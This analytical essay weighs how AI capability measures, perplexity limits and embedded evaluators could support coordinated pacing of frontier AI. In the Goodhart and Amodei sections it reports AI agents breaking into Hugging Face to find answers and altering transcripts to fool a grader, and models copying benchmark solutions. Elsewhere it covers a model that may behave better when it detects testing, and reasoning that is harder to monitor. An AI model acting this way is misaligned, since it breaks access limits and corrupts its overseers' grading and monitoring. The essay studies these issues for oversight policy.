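Evaluators can agree on what a term means and still handle it differently in a test. Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that block some requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that evaluators, who all knew what a refusal was, could either count one as a failure or pass the question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, recorded that the older model was used on roughly 8 per cent of the tasks in its main index. One published score for Claude Fable 5 may therefore measure that model alone, while another measures a combination of the two.

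Institutes with identical procedures can still choose different metrics. METR calculates one time horizon at which a model succeeds half the time and another at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was nearly two and a half times that of Opus 4.5 on the first metric, but only about 40 per cent longer on the second. Institutes may also use the same name for different measures. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that in November 2026 METR found Anthropic's progress on the ECI had roughly doubled in pace since October 2025. But Globaia notes that this trend uses Anthropic's own version of the index, so it is not directly comparable with Epoch AI's 14 points a year.

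Countries that share a metric must still choose a threshold. One might restrict models above an ECI of 150 and another those above 160, a gap of more than eight months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. More testing could not settle which threshold is right, because the answer depends on how much risk each country will accept. Companies face the same choice when they write their own rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announces that the model of that name meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. A government could trust every score in the announcement and still set a different threshold.

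A common threshold also does not ensure that countries will accept each other's results. If a Chinese laboratory reported a score of 148 for a Chinese model, American officials might suspect that the testers had not tried hard to bring out its abilities, and insist on testing it themselves. To accept the result, they would need a reason to trust the laboratory, such as access to its logs or a record of matching results on other models.

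A country can also accept another's test without the earlier agreements if it decides that the test, though different from its own, is strict enough. This is usually less work than making the tests identical, but it means their scores can't be compared in detail.

### A limit and its margin of error

Every test result contains some error, and a rule with a threshold has to allow for it. For example, countries might agree to restrict any model with an ECI above 150, using a test with a standard error of 3 points. About two-thirds of repeated results would then fall within 3 points of a model's true value. (Both numbers are illustrative. The best models reached 150 in 2025, and Epoch AI's published ranges for the leading models of mid-2026 imply a standard error of about 2.) Because high scores are the dangerous ones, a model passes if its result is below the pass mark.

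If the pass mark is the limit itself, a model whose true value is 152 will wrongly pass whenever the error lowers its result by more than 2 points, or two-thirds of a standard error. This happens about 25 per cent of the time if the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). A model at exactly 150 passes half the time.

Regulators who want to be stricter can lower the pass mark. To hold the chance of passing a model truly at 150 to 5 per cent, they must place the mark 1.645 standard errors below the limit:

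150 − 1.645 × 3 ≈ 145

Metrologists, who study measurement, call this safety margin a guard band.

| True ECI of the model | Chance of passing, mark at 150 | Chance of passing, mark at 145 |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | over 99% | 95% |
| 145 | 95% | 50% |
| 148 | 75% | 16% |
| 150 | 50% | 5% |
| 152 | 25% | 1% |

The guard band shifts the burden of measurement error from the public to developers and their customers. Without it, a quarter of the models with a true value of 152 reach the market, but it also causes a model with a true value of 148, which is within the limit, to fail 84 per cent of the time. A developer who wants a 95 per cent chance of passing must aim for a true value of about 140, ten points below the legal limit. At 14 points a year, that means staying over eight months further behind the frontier than the law requires.

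More precise tests would lessen this problem. Halving the standard error to 1.5 points would let regulators raise the mark to about 147.5 with the same protection. Testers could do this by running the full test four times and averaging the results, if the errors were independent. But a poor scaffold would lower all four results alike, and averaging would not reveal it.

One common test may not work well both for checking models against a limit and for tracking progress, because its precision depends on the difficulty of its questions. The forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a thousand questions of similar difficulty measure ability precisely near that level but reveal little about models far above or below it. A regulator with a single limit on ability could therefore concentrate the questions around that limit. A test for tracking progress over several years would need a wider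 spread of difficulty and would be less precise at any one level.

Countries also need to agree on the guard band. If two countries share a limit of 150 but only one uses the guard band, a model with a measured score of 147 will be legal in one and restricted in the other.

### Goodhart's law

These calculations assume that nobody behaves differently because of the test. But a measure tends to become less informative once rewards or restrictions depend on it. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four forms of it: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

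The regressional form of Goodhart's law arises because selecting on a noisy measure also selects for lucky errors. Suppose the pass mark is 150, lower scores are better, and a model whose true score is 152 has a 25 per cent chance of passing one test. If its developer can take the best of three results, the chance rises to 58 per cent, assuming independent errors. Mutual acceptance could raise it further. If ten countries each tested the model and a pass in any of them counted everywhere, its chance of passing would be about 95 per cent. Countries that accept each other's results would therefore also need a rule on retests.

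In the extremal form, a relationship that holds for ordinary cases breaks down in unusual ones, and the rule pushes people towards the unusual ones. For example, a general-purpose model with a high ECI will often be good at hacking too, so a rule might limit the ECI in order to limit hacking skill. A company could then build a specialist hacking model that easily stays under the limit, because, as Epoch AI acknowledges, highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own field.

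The causal form arises when people raise the score without raising the ability that normally produces it, which can happen when they train a model on a benchmark's format and style. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than other developers. If so, the ECI makes those models look closer to the frontier than they are.

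The adversarial form is deliberately gaming the test, or at least finding a way round it. On SWE-Bench Pro, some models copied the correct solution from a project's stored history instead of working it out. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with another test in its programming index, the score for OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76, and the order of the leading systems changed.

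Most evidence of gaming comes from benchmarks on which companies want high scores. A legal limit would give them a reason to want low ones. A developer could test its model with weak tools, little computing time or careless instructions, and it would be hard to prove that the poor result was intentional. If the measure is to support such a limit, the most important part of the procedure to harmonise is therefore how testers try to elicit a model's abilities, because an otherwise perfect test will miss an ability that nobody has tried to bring out.

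*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025), a review of about 100 studies, lists gaming and poor incentives among the systemic flaws in benchmarks. A single international measure would increase the pressure to game results, because every developer would prepare for the same test. To limit this, testers could keep the questions secret or replace them often. But other countries cannot easily check a secret test, and each replacement makes it harder to compare new results with old ones.

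## A test case: perplexity as a shared yardstick

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI proposed a specific metric that every leading developer could report and agree to limit. Microsoft answered the same day with a figure for one of its models, and Anthropic answered on 4 December with data and objections. All three companies are American and support shared measures, so their exchange is a fairly easy test of whether developers can agree on one now.

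### What log-perplexity measures

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict text. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model learns to assign a probability to each possible next token. Developers then test the model on text they kept out of its training data. Log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, reflects how much probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next.

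Suppose the test text is a line of code, "total += price", and the tokenizer splits it into "total", "+=" and "price". The model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. Its log-perplexity is the average of their negative logarithms:

(−ln 0.5 − ln 0.8 − ln 0.25) ÷ 3 = (0.69 + 0.22 + 1.39) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.77

A model that was certain of every correct token would score 0, so lower is better. (Perplexity itself is e^0.77, or about 2.2. The model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing between slightly more than two equally likely tokens.)

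OpenAI tests its models on code from its own internal codebase. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, links several scores to abilities in OpenAI's article on perplexity. The middle column below gives the probability per token that would produce each score, assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|
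| about 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: productive step-by-step reasoning |
| about 0.76 | 47% | Breakthroughs on open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

These small differences compound with each token. Over a 100-token passage, a model at 0.76 gives the correct text a probability about ten billion times higher than a model at 0.99 does.

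### OpenAI's proposal

Pachocki argues that loss could serve as a warning of abilities nobody is testing for yet. OpenAI did not know in advance at what loss each ability would appear, but new abilities kept appearing as loss fell. He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and on a safety milestone they must reach before crossing it. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

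He set neither a first limit nor a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The top of the 0.68 to 0.70 range would be a natural place for a limit, and OpenAI may reach it soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. An unreleased OpenAI model from November has already reached 0.732, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Getting from there to 0.70 would take OpenAI about two and a half months at the faster rate and nearly a year and a half at the slower one.

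The rate to expect depends on why the fall sped up. Pachocki attributes the speed-up mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of improvements at once. If so, the fast rate may not last. According to thezvi, Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though thezvi doubts this but considers it possible.

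Pachocki lists four weaknesses of perplexity as a shared measure:

- Developers use different test data and different mixtures of training data, so their figures are hard to compare.
- Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task that people care about.
- It misses progress outside pretraining. Most notably, models became much more capable when they learned to reason step by step, and this did not lower their perplexity.
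- Nobody knows the lowest possible score.

The last of these would matter more as models improved. Part of any text is impossible to predict, such as a programmer's choice of name for a variable. If the lowest possible loss were 0.60, a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable error, and a fall from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half of what was left. A rule that let companies lower their loss by the same amount each year would therefore permit bigger and bigger advances.

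Loss figures are normally a trade secret, and Pachocki acknowledges that publishing them gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. But OpenAI also has something to gain, because its chart advertises a year of rapid progress, and a company whose own code served as the test data would have an advantage over rivals that had never seen it.

### Microsoft's figure and the tokenizer problem

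Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, reported that the company's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test data. In his statement, which thezvi quotes, he put it in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A base model has finished pretraining but not the later stages of training. Suleyman backed OpenAI's openness but did not commit Microsoft to a limit.

Microsoft also had a commercial reason to reply quickly. Faisal (2026) points out in *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* that the figure shows how close Microsoft has come to a frontier it once relied on OpenAI to reach.

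The two companies' figures are comparable because Microsoft had access to OpenAI's data and uses the same tokenizer. Most developers have neither. Suppose another company's tokenizer splits "total += price" into four tokens instead of three by separating the plus sign from the equals sign. If its model gives the whole line the same probability as the first model did (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.1), it has predicted the code equally well. But log-perplexity divides by the number of tokens, so the first model scores 0.77 and the second 0.58. The 0.19 gap is larger than OpenAI's whole improvement from GPT-4 to the model that made the mathematical breakthroughs.

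Suleyman suggests that developers may need to report bits per byte instead. This measure takes the model's total uncertainty about a text, using logarithms to base 2, and divides it by the length of the text in bytes, which does not depend on how anyone splits it up. The line of code has 14 characters, including spaces, and each takes up one byte. Both models therefore get the same score:

−log₂(0.1) ÷ 14 ≈ 0.24

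The problem can also arise within one company. OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that its chart may not correct for the change.

Converting the unit takes only arithmetic, but the companies would still need common test data, and OpenAI is unlikely to hand its internal code to every competitor. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, analysed the proposal on 2 December. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) considered the need for common data a fairly minor obstacle in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, because a third party could easily build a dataset for all the leading companies.

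Building the dataset may be easier than agreeing on what goes into it. A developer that trains mostly on code will do better on code than on novels, and a Chinese developer might want more Chinese text. Pachocki himself warns that how well GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code is a poor guide to their general abilities, given what OpenAI trained them on. The third party would also have to keep the data secret, since a developer could otherwise train on it.

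### Anthropic's reply

On 30 November, a few hours after Anthropic announced that it would delay its next major pretraining run, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published a further statement. They proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Such a limit would need a measure that compares models with people, and a loss figure does not make that comparison.

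Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published his company's own loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He praised Pachocki's article and called loss an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining. But he saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

The new figures also show the comparison problem. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, but this does not make Claude's pretraining three times as good. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company uses its own data and units, so people can compare only the shapes of the two curves.

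Kaplan's first objection is that loss does not register gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for doing well. To show this, he set OpenAI's loss figures beside scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). 机器之心 and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* report the same numbers:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
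|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points below it. If companies had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, they would have had to stop GPT-4.5 but not o3, the more capable model.

Anthropic has an interest in this comparison and calculated the index scores itself, so an outside check is useful. Epoch AI's public version of the index gives o1 a score of 142.7 and o3 147.1, close to Anthropic's figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern. All three had a loss of about 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then to about 140.

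These figures are strong evidence against a limit on loss alone. They are weaker evidence against Pachocki's proposal, since he named this problem himself and wanted limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Larsen and colleagues had already argued that the gap made the proposal incomplete but not harmful, because companies could add other limits later. But they also thought existing base models might be good enough for later training alone to produce an AI better than the best human researchers. Such a system could probably build even more capable ones despite a limit on perplexity.

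The relationship between loss and ability does not seem stable enough for negotiators to solve the problem with a table that converts each loss figure into an expected level of ability. According to 机器之心, METR found that growth in the ECI had not sped up in 2026 nearly as much as the fall in OpenAI's loss. A table based on earlier years would therefore have predicted a bigger jump in ability than the index showed.

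### Making the number worse on purpose

Kaplan's second objection is a case of Goodhart's law. If rules limit how low a model's loss can go, a developer gains by making its model look weaker than it is. It could raise the loss without weakening the finished model by changing how it winds down the last part of pretraining, or by formatting the test data differently from the training data. This would not hurt sales, because customers do not pay for low loss. But Kaplan argues that to get a low score on a capability index, a company would have to make its product worse or lie about the results, and auditors would be more likely to catch a lie.

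He may be overstating the difference. A developer could also get a low index score through deliberately weak elicitation. Customers would probably notice if a released model did much better in use than in the company's tests. But an internal model has no customers to notice this, and those are the models a company would use to speed up its own research.

In an extreme example of gaming from Larsen and colleagues, a company could build a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity would be infinite. Auditors would easily spot this trick, but other cases are harder to judge. If a company begins training its models to predict several tokens at once, its loss on the standard test might get worse. The company might be evading the limit, or it might have found a better way to train.

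### Which kind of training is riskier

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, each a set of tasks with rewards. If one of them rewards the wrong thing, intensive training can teach the model to pursue high scores by any means.

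His evidence includes automated tests for misaligned behaviour on four Claude models that went through later training together. Lower scores are better:

| Model, from the smallest base model to the largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The models with more pretraining behaved better, as Kaplan's argument predicts. But he calls the evidence preliminary because Fable 5.2 also showed the most evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that it was being tested. It might have scored well partly because it behaves better when it detects a test.

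Some evidence also supports OpenAI's side. Kaplan accepts that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which gives chain-of-thought monitors less to check. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning became somewhat less legible, and Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. Kaplan replies that companies can also use stronger models as monitors, and he still thinks limiting only pretraining is riskier.

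Four models and a few observations about monitoring are not enough to show whether a common limit on pretraining would make AI safer or more dangerous. To find out, researchers would have to train models with different mixtures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, bring them to similar levels of ability, and compare how they behave when they do not know anyone is testing them.

A limit could also create problems later. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could spend the waiting time finding better training methods. Larsen and colleagues worried that thieves could steal these unused methods, or that a company could apply them all at once after the limit ended. They still thought a perplexity limit judged by a reasonable third party would do more good than harm, but they preferred one that also restricted research on new pretraining methods.

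### Kaplan's alternatives

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add several other measures and safeguards:

- a capability index such as the ECI, which developers would apply after all the training stages;
- direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring;
- a record of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how far people remain involved;
- embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's;
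- a waiting period of some days between finishing a new model and using it for research on stronger AI.

Experience with training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, is one reason not to rely on a single number. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 operations as a threshold for identifying frontier models. But Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than that, including some that advanced the frontier, because better methods achieve more with the same computing power. Anthropic has been asking for a threshold ten times lower since June 2026. Kaplan considers loss a much better guide to ability than training compute, but better methods could make loss less reliable too, as reinforcement learning already has.

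His preferred index needs harmonising as well. In Anthropic's published figures, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra 176.4. But Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's model in its publicly available one. This favours Anthropic, and some or all of Claude's three-point lead may come from the difference in elicitation.

Anthropic had also just sold shares to the public and had a new flagship model to train. A limit on pretraining could affect its future products and share price, while an index on which its models lead is good publicity. These interests are a reason to check Anthropic's numbers, and Epoch AI's scores for o1 and o3 suggest the main comparison is sound.

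### What the companies could negotiate now

Several of these disagreements are about procedure. Companies could agree to report bits per byte, ask a third party to build and guard a common dataset, and test every model on a capability index with the same tools and computing time. They could also choose a judge, which Pachocki's proposal lacks. None of this requires a scientific discovery, and some of it has begun. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedded evaluators, and Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Even before they agree on common data, each company could publish its own loss figures over time. As thezvi argues, the most useful thing at first is to see how fast each developer's models are improving on its earlier ones.

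Other disagreements need research to settle, such as how much ability a given loss will yield after reinforcement learning, or whether a limit on pretraining would produce safer models. If negotiators wrote an answer into a standard now, they would be guessing, and companies might build their training around the guess.

The safety milestone depends on research most of all. Companies could agree on a limit of 0.70 within weeks, but they would also need a way to tell when they could understand and monitor models well enough to go past it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes why this is difficult. Nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet, so researchers rely on limited tests and observations of models in use, and it is still unclear how well these results carry over to unfamiliar situations. One OpenAI study looked at models that often reasoned about the purpose of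 a test. They respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the reverse of what one might expect from a model trying to impress its examiners. The tests still helped to show which models would behave better than others, but ranking models cannot establish that monitoring is good enough to meet the milestone.

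## The argument that coordination needs a common measure first

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about perplexity, but both assume that companies will accept a limit more readily if they can check that their rivals are keeping to it. That assumption is the starting point for an argument that harmonisation should take priority:

1. Competition discourages caution, because a developer or country that slows down may lose ground to one that does not.
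2. Developers and states would hold back if they were sure that the others were doing so too.
3. They cannot be sure without a measure that all of them accept.
4. No such measure exists.
5. Agreeing on one would therefore do more for safety than further research would.

The last step is the priority claim itself, and somebody could accept the other four and still reject it.

### Amodei's pacing essays

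Much of this reasoning appears in two essays by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, although he asks for inspectors inside companies rather than an agreed test. In September 2026 he warned that commercial incentives can set off a "race to the bottom". He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He was also worried by an incident in July, when OpenAI was testing an unreleased model on hacking tasks and its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to look for the answers. The agents then altered the transcripts of their activity to trick the automated grader, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. Amodei feared that more capable agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage.

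Amodei proposed three steps, which he says need not happen strictly in order. First, each leading company would host embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. Third, the governments of those countries would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei considers the evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

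The second essay shows how close the race is. Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

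Yet Anthropic did delay, apparently without any assurance that Google or OpenAI would do the same. Competition discourages caution but does not prevent it, and can sometimes reward it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that those companies then become more interested in the practice "almost without fail". This is his own account, and the commentator thezvi worries that some candidates may name a practice to seem like a good fit. Even if Amodei is right, a company might copy a popular practice and still refuse to give up months of progress.

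### A game of restraint

A simple game shows when a measure could change a company's decision. Two companies each choose to restrain themselves or race, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives one company's payoffs, and the other's are the same. The units are invented and cover the company's profits and its share of the risk of disaster.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
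| Company restrains | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

Both do best if both restrain. But a company that restrains alone gets nothing, so it has to consider how likely its rival is to restrain. If p is that chance, then on average:

restraining pays 4p

racing pays 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

If p is the chance that a company's rival restrains, restraining is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ 2 + p, so p must be at least 2/3. A company that puts the chance at 50 per cent will race, although it would prefer that both restrain, and its rival may be racing for the same reason.

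Suppose that inspectors now examine the rival early on. A restrained company passes the inspection 90 per cent of the time and a racing one 20 per cent. If the rival passes, the chance that it is restraining rises from 50 per cent to:

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 82 per cent

This is above two-thirds, so the company restrains. But if a racing rival can hide its model's abilities and pass 60 per cent of the time, a pass raises the chance to only 60 per cent, and the company races. So the inspection has to be hard to cheat, and the company has to believe that it is.

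The result also depends on how much a company gains by racing against a restrained rival. If it gains 5 instead of 3, racing is better whatever the rival does, because the company gets 5 rather than 4 against a restrained rival and 2 rather than 0 against a racing one. Game theorists call this version a prisoner's dilemma and the earlier one a stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, no measure helps by itself, because a company would still race even if it knew for certain that its rival was restrained.

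That game lacks enforcement. A penalty of 2 for racing against a restrained rival would reduce the payoff from 5 to 3 and restore the first game. Measurement would then become useful again, because nobody can punish a breach without detecting it. If inspectors caught only half of the breaches, the penalty would have to be 4.

The rival could also enforce restraint if the companies faced the same choice every few months. A company that raced would gain 1 in the first round (5 instead of 4) but lose 2 in every later round (2 instead of 4), once the rival noticed and raced too. Restraint would then be worthwhile if, after each round, there was at least a one in three chance of another. This works only if the rival notices quickly and the first round does not settle the contest. A company that expected its AI to start building its own successors might think one round's lead was enough to win.

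Safety research also changes the payoffs in this game, because it makes the time gained by restraint more valuable. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones, but he calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". The table below shows how likely a company must think its rival is to show restraint before it will do so itself, under different payoffs.

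| Version of the game | Chance needed |
|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 67% |
| Racing against a restrained rival pays 3.5 | 80% |
| Racing against a restrained rival pays 5 | No chance is high enough |
| Joint restraint pays 5, because research makes better use of the time | 50% |
| Joint restraint pays 3, because of legal costs | 100% |

### Which game are they playing?

Nobody knows the real payoffs, but there is some evidence of what companies and governments want. Lawfare quotes a leading developer as expecting to slow down or pause if others near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner". After Amodei's first essay, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all expressed support. More than 1,300 employees of American AI companies have asked the government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development, according to Fist and Khan, in *Should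 we "pace" AI self-improvement?*

These statements suggest a stag hunt, in which each company would hold back if the others did. But they are weak evidence, because a company that intended to race would have good reason to make the same promise.

Governments sounded more like players in a prisoner's dilemma. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins". China dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook", and the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China's AI. These positions may be softening, as the White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though a hotline does not limit anyone's AI development.

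Amodei wants talks with China on safety while the United States keeps its export controls on advanced chips, and he opposes any slowdown that would let China overtake. Chinese officials might hesitate if they conclude that joint restraint on these terms would preserve an American lead, and a better test would not change their minds.

Antitrust law is another obstacle to coordination among companies. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of antitrust action may deter companies from cooperating on safety even when cooperation is clearly beneficial. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of their products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, points out that the complaint relies almost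 entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety talks would need a narrow legal waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one.

A common measure would not remove this obstacle and could make it worse, because a published limit signed by several companies would be clearer evidence of an agreement than a few essays and posts. In the game, if expected legal costs reduced the payoff of joint restraint from 4 to 3, restraint would be as good as racing only if a company were certain that its rival would also hold back.

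### What a rival has to be able to check

The third step of the argument, that nobody can be sure without a measure all accept, is too strong. In the game, each company needs information about its rival that it trusts. The rival need not trust the same information. American officials could rely on their own test of Chinese models, and Chinese officials on theirs of American models, if each side had enough access. (The United States and the Soviet Union relied partly on their own instruments to check limits on nuclear tests.)

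A common measure matters most when a commitment is defined by a capability level. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating the timing of AI development "above a specified capability level". If two countries agreed on such a level but tested for it differently, an ordinary difference in elicitation could look like cheating, and one country might start racing in response.

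Other promises are easier to check. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it lets a new frontier model work on future models, except for safety research, and Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. An evaluator with access to the company's records could check the dates without scoring the model. But the rule covers only models that advance the frontier, so someone still has to judge which models do.

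### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The administration prefers that term to artificial intelligence.) The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Under the Accord, each company should:

- monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use;
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
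- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that problems are fixed.

The accord sets no single testing method and appoints no common auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding" (Eastland, 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). He also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

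Companies would find it difficult to compare their controls using the Accord alone. One company could hire an auditor who spent months trying to get past its controls, while another hired one who spent a week reading its monitoring reports. Both would have followed the Accord, but neither could tell from the two audits whose controls were better. This supports the claim that companies have no measure they all accept.

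The Accord also counts against the argument in one respect, because rival companies accepted outside checks before agreeing how to measure anything. However, they had little to lose, since the commitments did not appear to go much further than existing ones, according to Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, and none of the four requires a company to slow down. Companies might insist on a precise method of measurement only when a bad result could delay their progress by months.

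The regular meetings may matter most. The Center for AI Safety suggests they could work like the antitrust waiver Amodei wanted, and the Accord leaves open turning its steps into law. The companies would then have a place to agree on a common method, though only among themselves and only in the United States.

### A few trusted evaluators

The companies might not need to agree on a method. If the same few evaluators worked inside every leading company and used their own methods consistently, their reports would be comparable without negotiation between governments. This is the most serious objection to the argument, because rivals would still get the assurance they need, and would get it sooner.

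The idea is older than Amodei's essays. In one version of the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, a single auditor tests the models of several developers, who all agree to pause if any of the models fails. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) compares AI with other industries, where independent auditors examine confidential information and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on.

Part of this system already exists. METR has investigated both the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI and the faster progress at Anthropic, so two competitors let the same outsiders examine sensitive matters within a few months. Most standards bodies take longer than that to draft a document. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that developers start hosting such evaluators now, with continuous assessments and detailed public reports at least every three months.

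Even an evaluator inside a company may be unable to show whether the company's models are safe, because evaluators can read every log and still lack a valid test of what they want to know. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point in its title. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the specific settings of a test. If every company used the same evaluator, their results would be comparable, but the evaluator might repeat the same mistake at each company.

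Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a partial remedy. Developers would make specific claims about safety, and evaluators would try to verify or disprove them and publish the results. For example, a company might claim that its monitoring would detect an AI agent trying to copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Evaluators could stage such attempts and count how many the monitoring missed. Apollo warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

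Access is also still incomplete. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and too little time. The new arrangements should improve on this, but thezvi reports that companies have not given evaluators everything employees can see, partly to protect their intellectual property. thezvi also notes that some of the findings that most shaped METR's conclusions about Anthropic did not appear in the public report. A rival deciding whether to restrain itself would have to take METR's word for them.

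An evaluator might hesitate to do so because it depends on the companies it examines. Companies grant access voluntarily, and evaluators have to stay on a company's "good side", one person told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). The American Conservative objects to funding and family links between METR's supporters and Anthropic's leadership, although METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The magazine also reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting firm, $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

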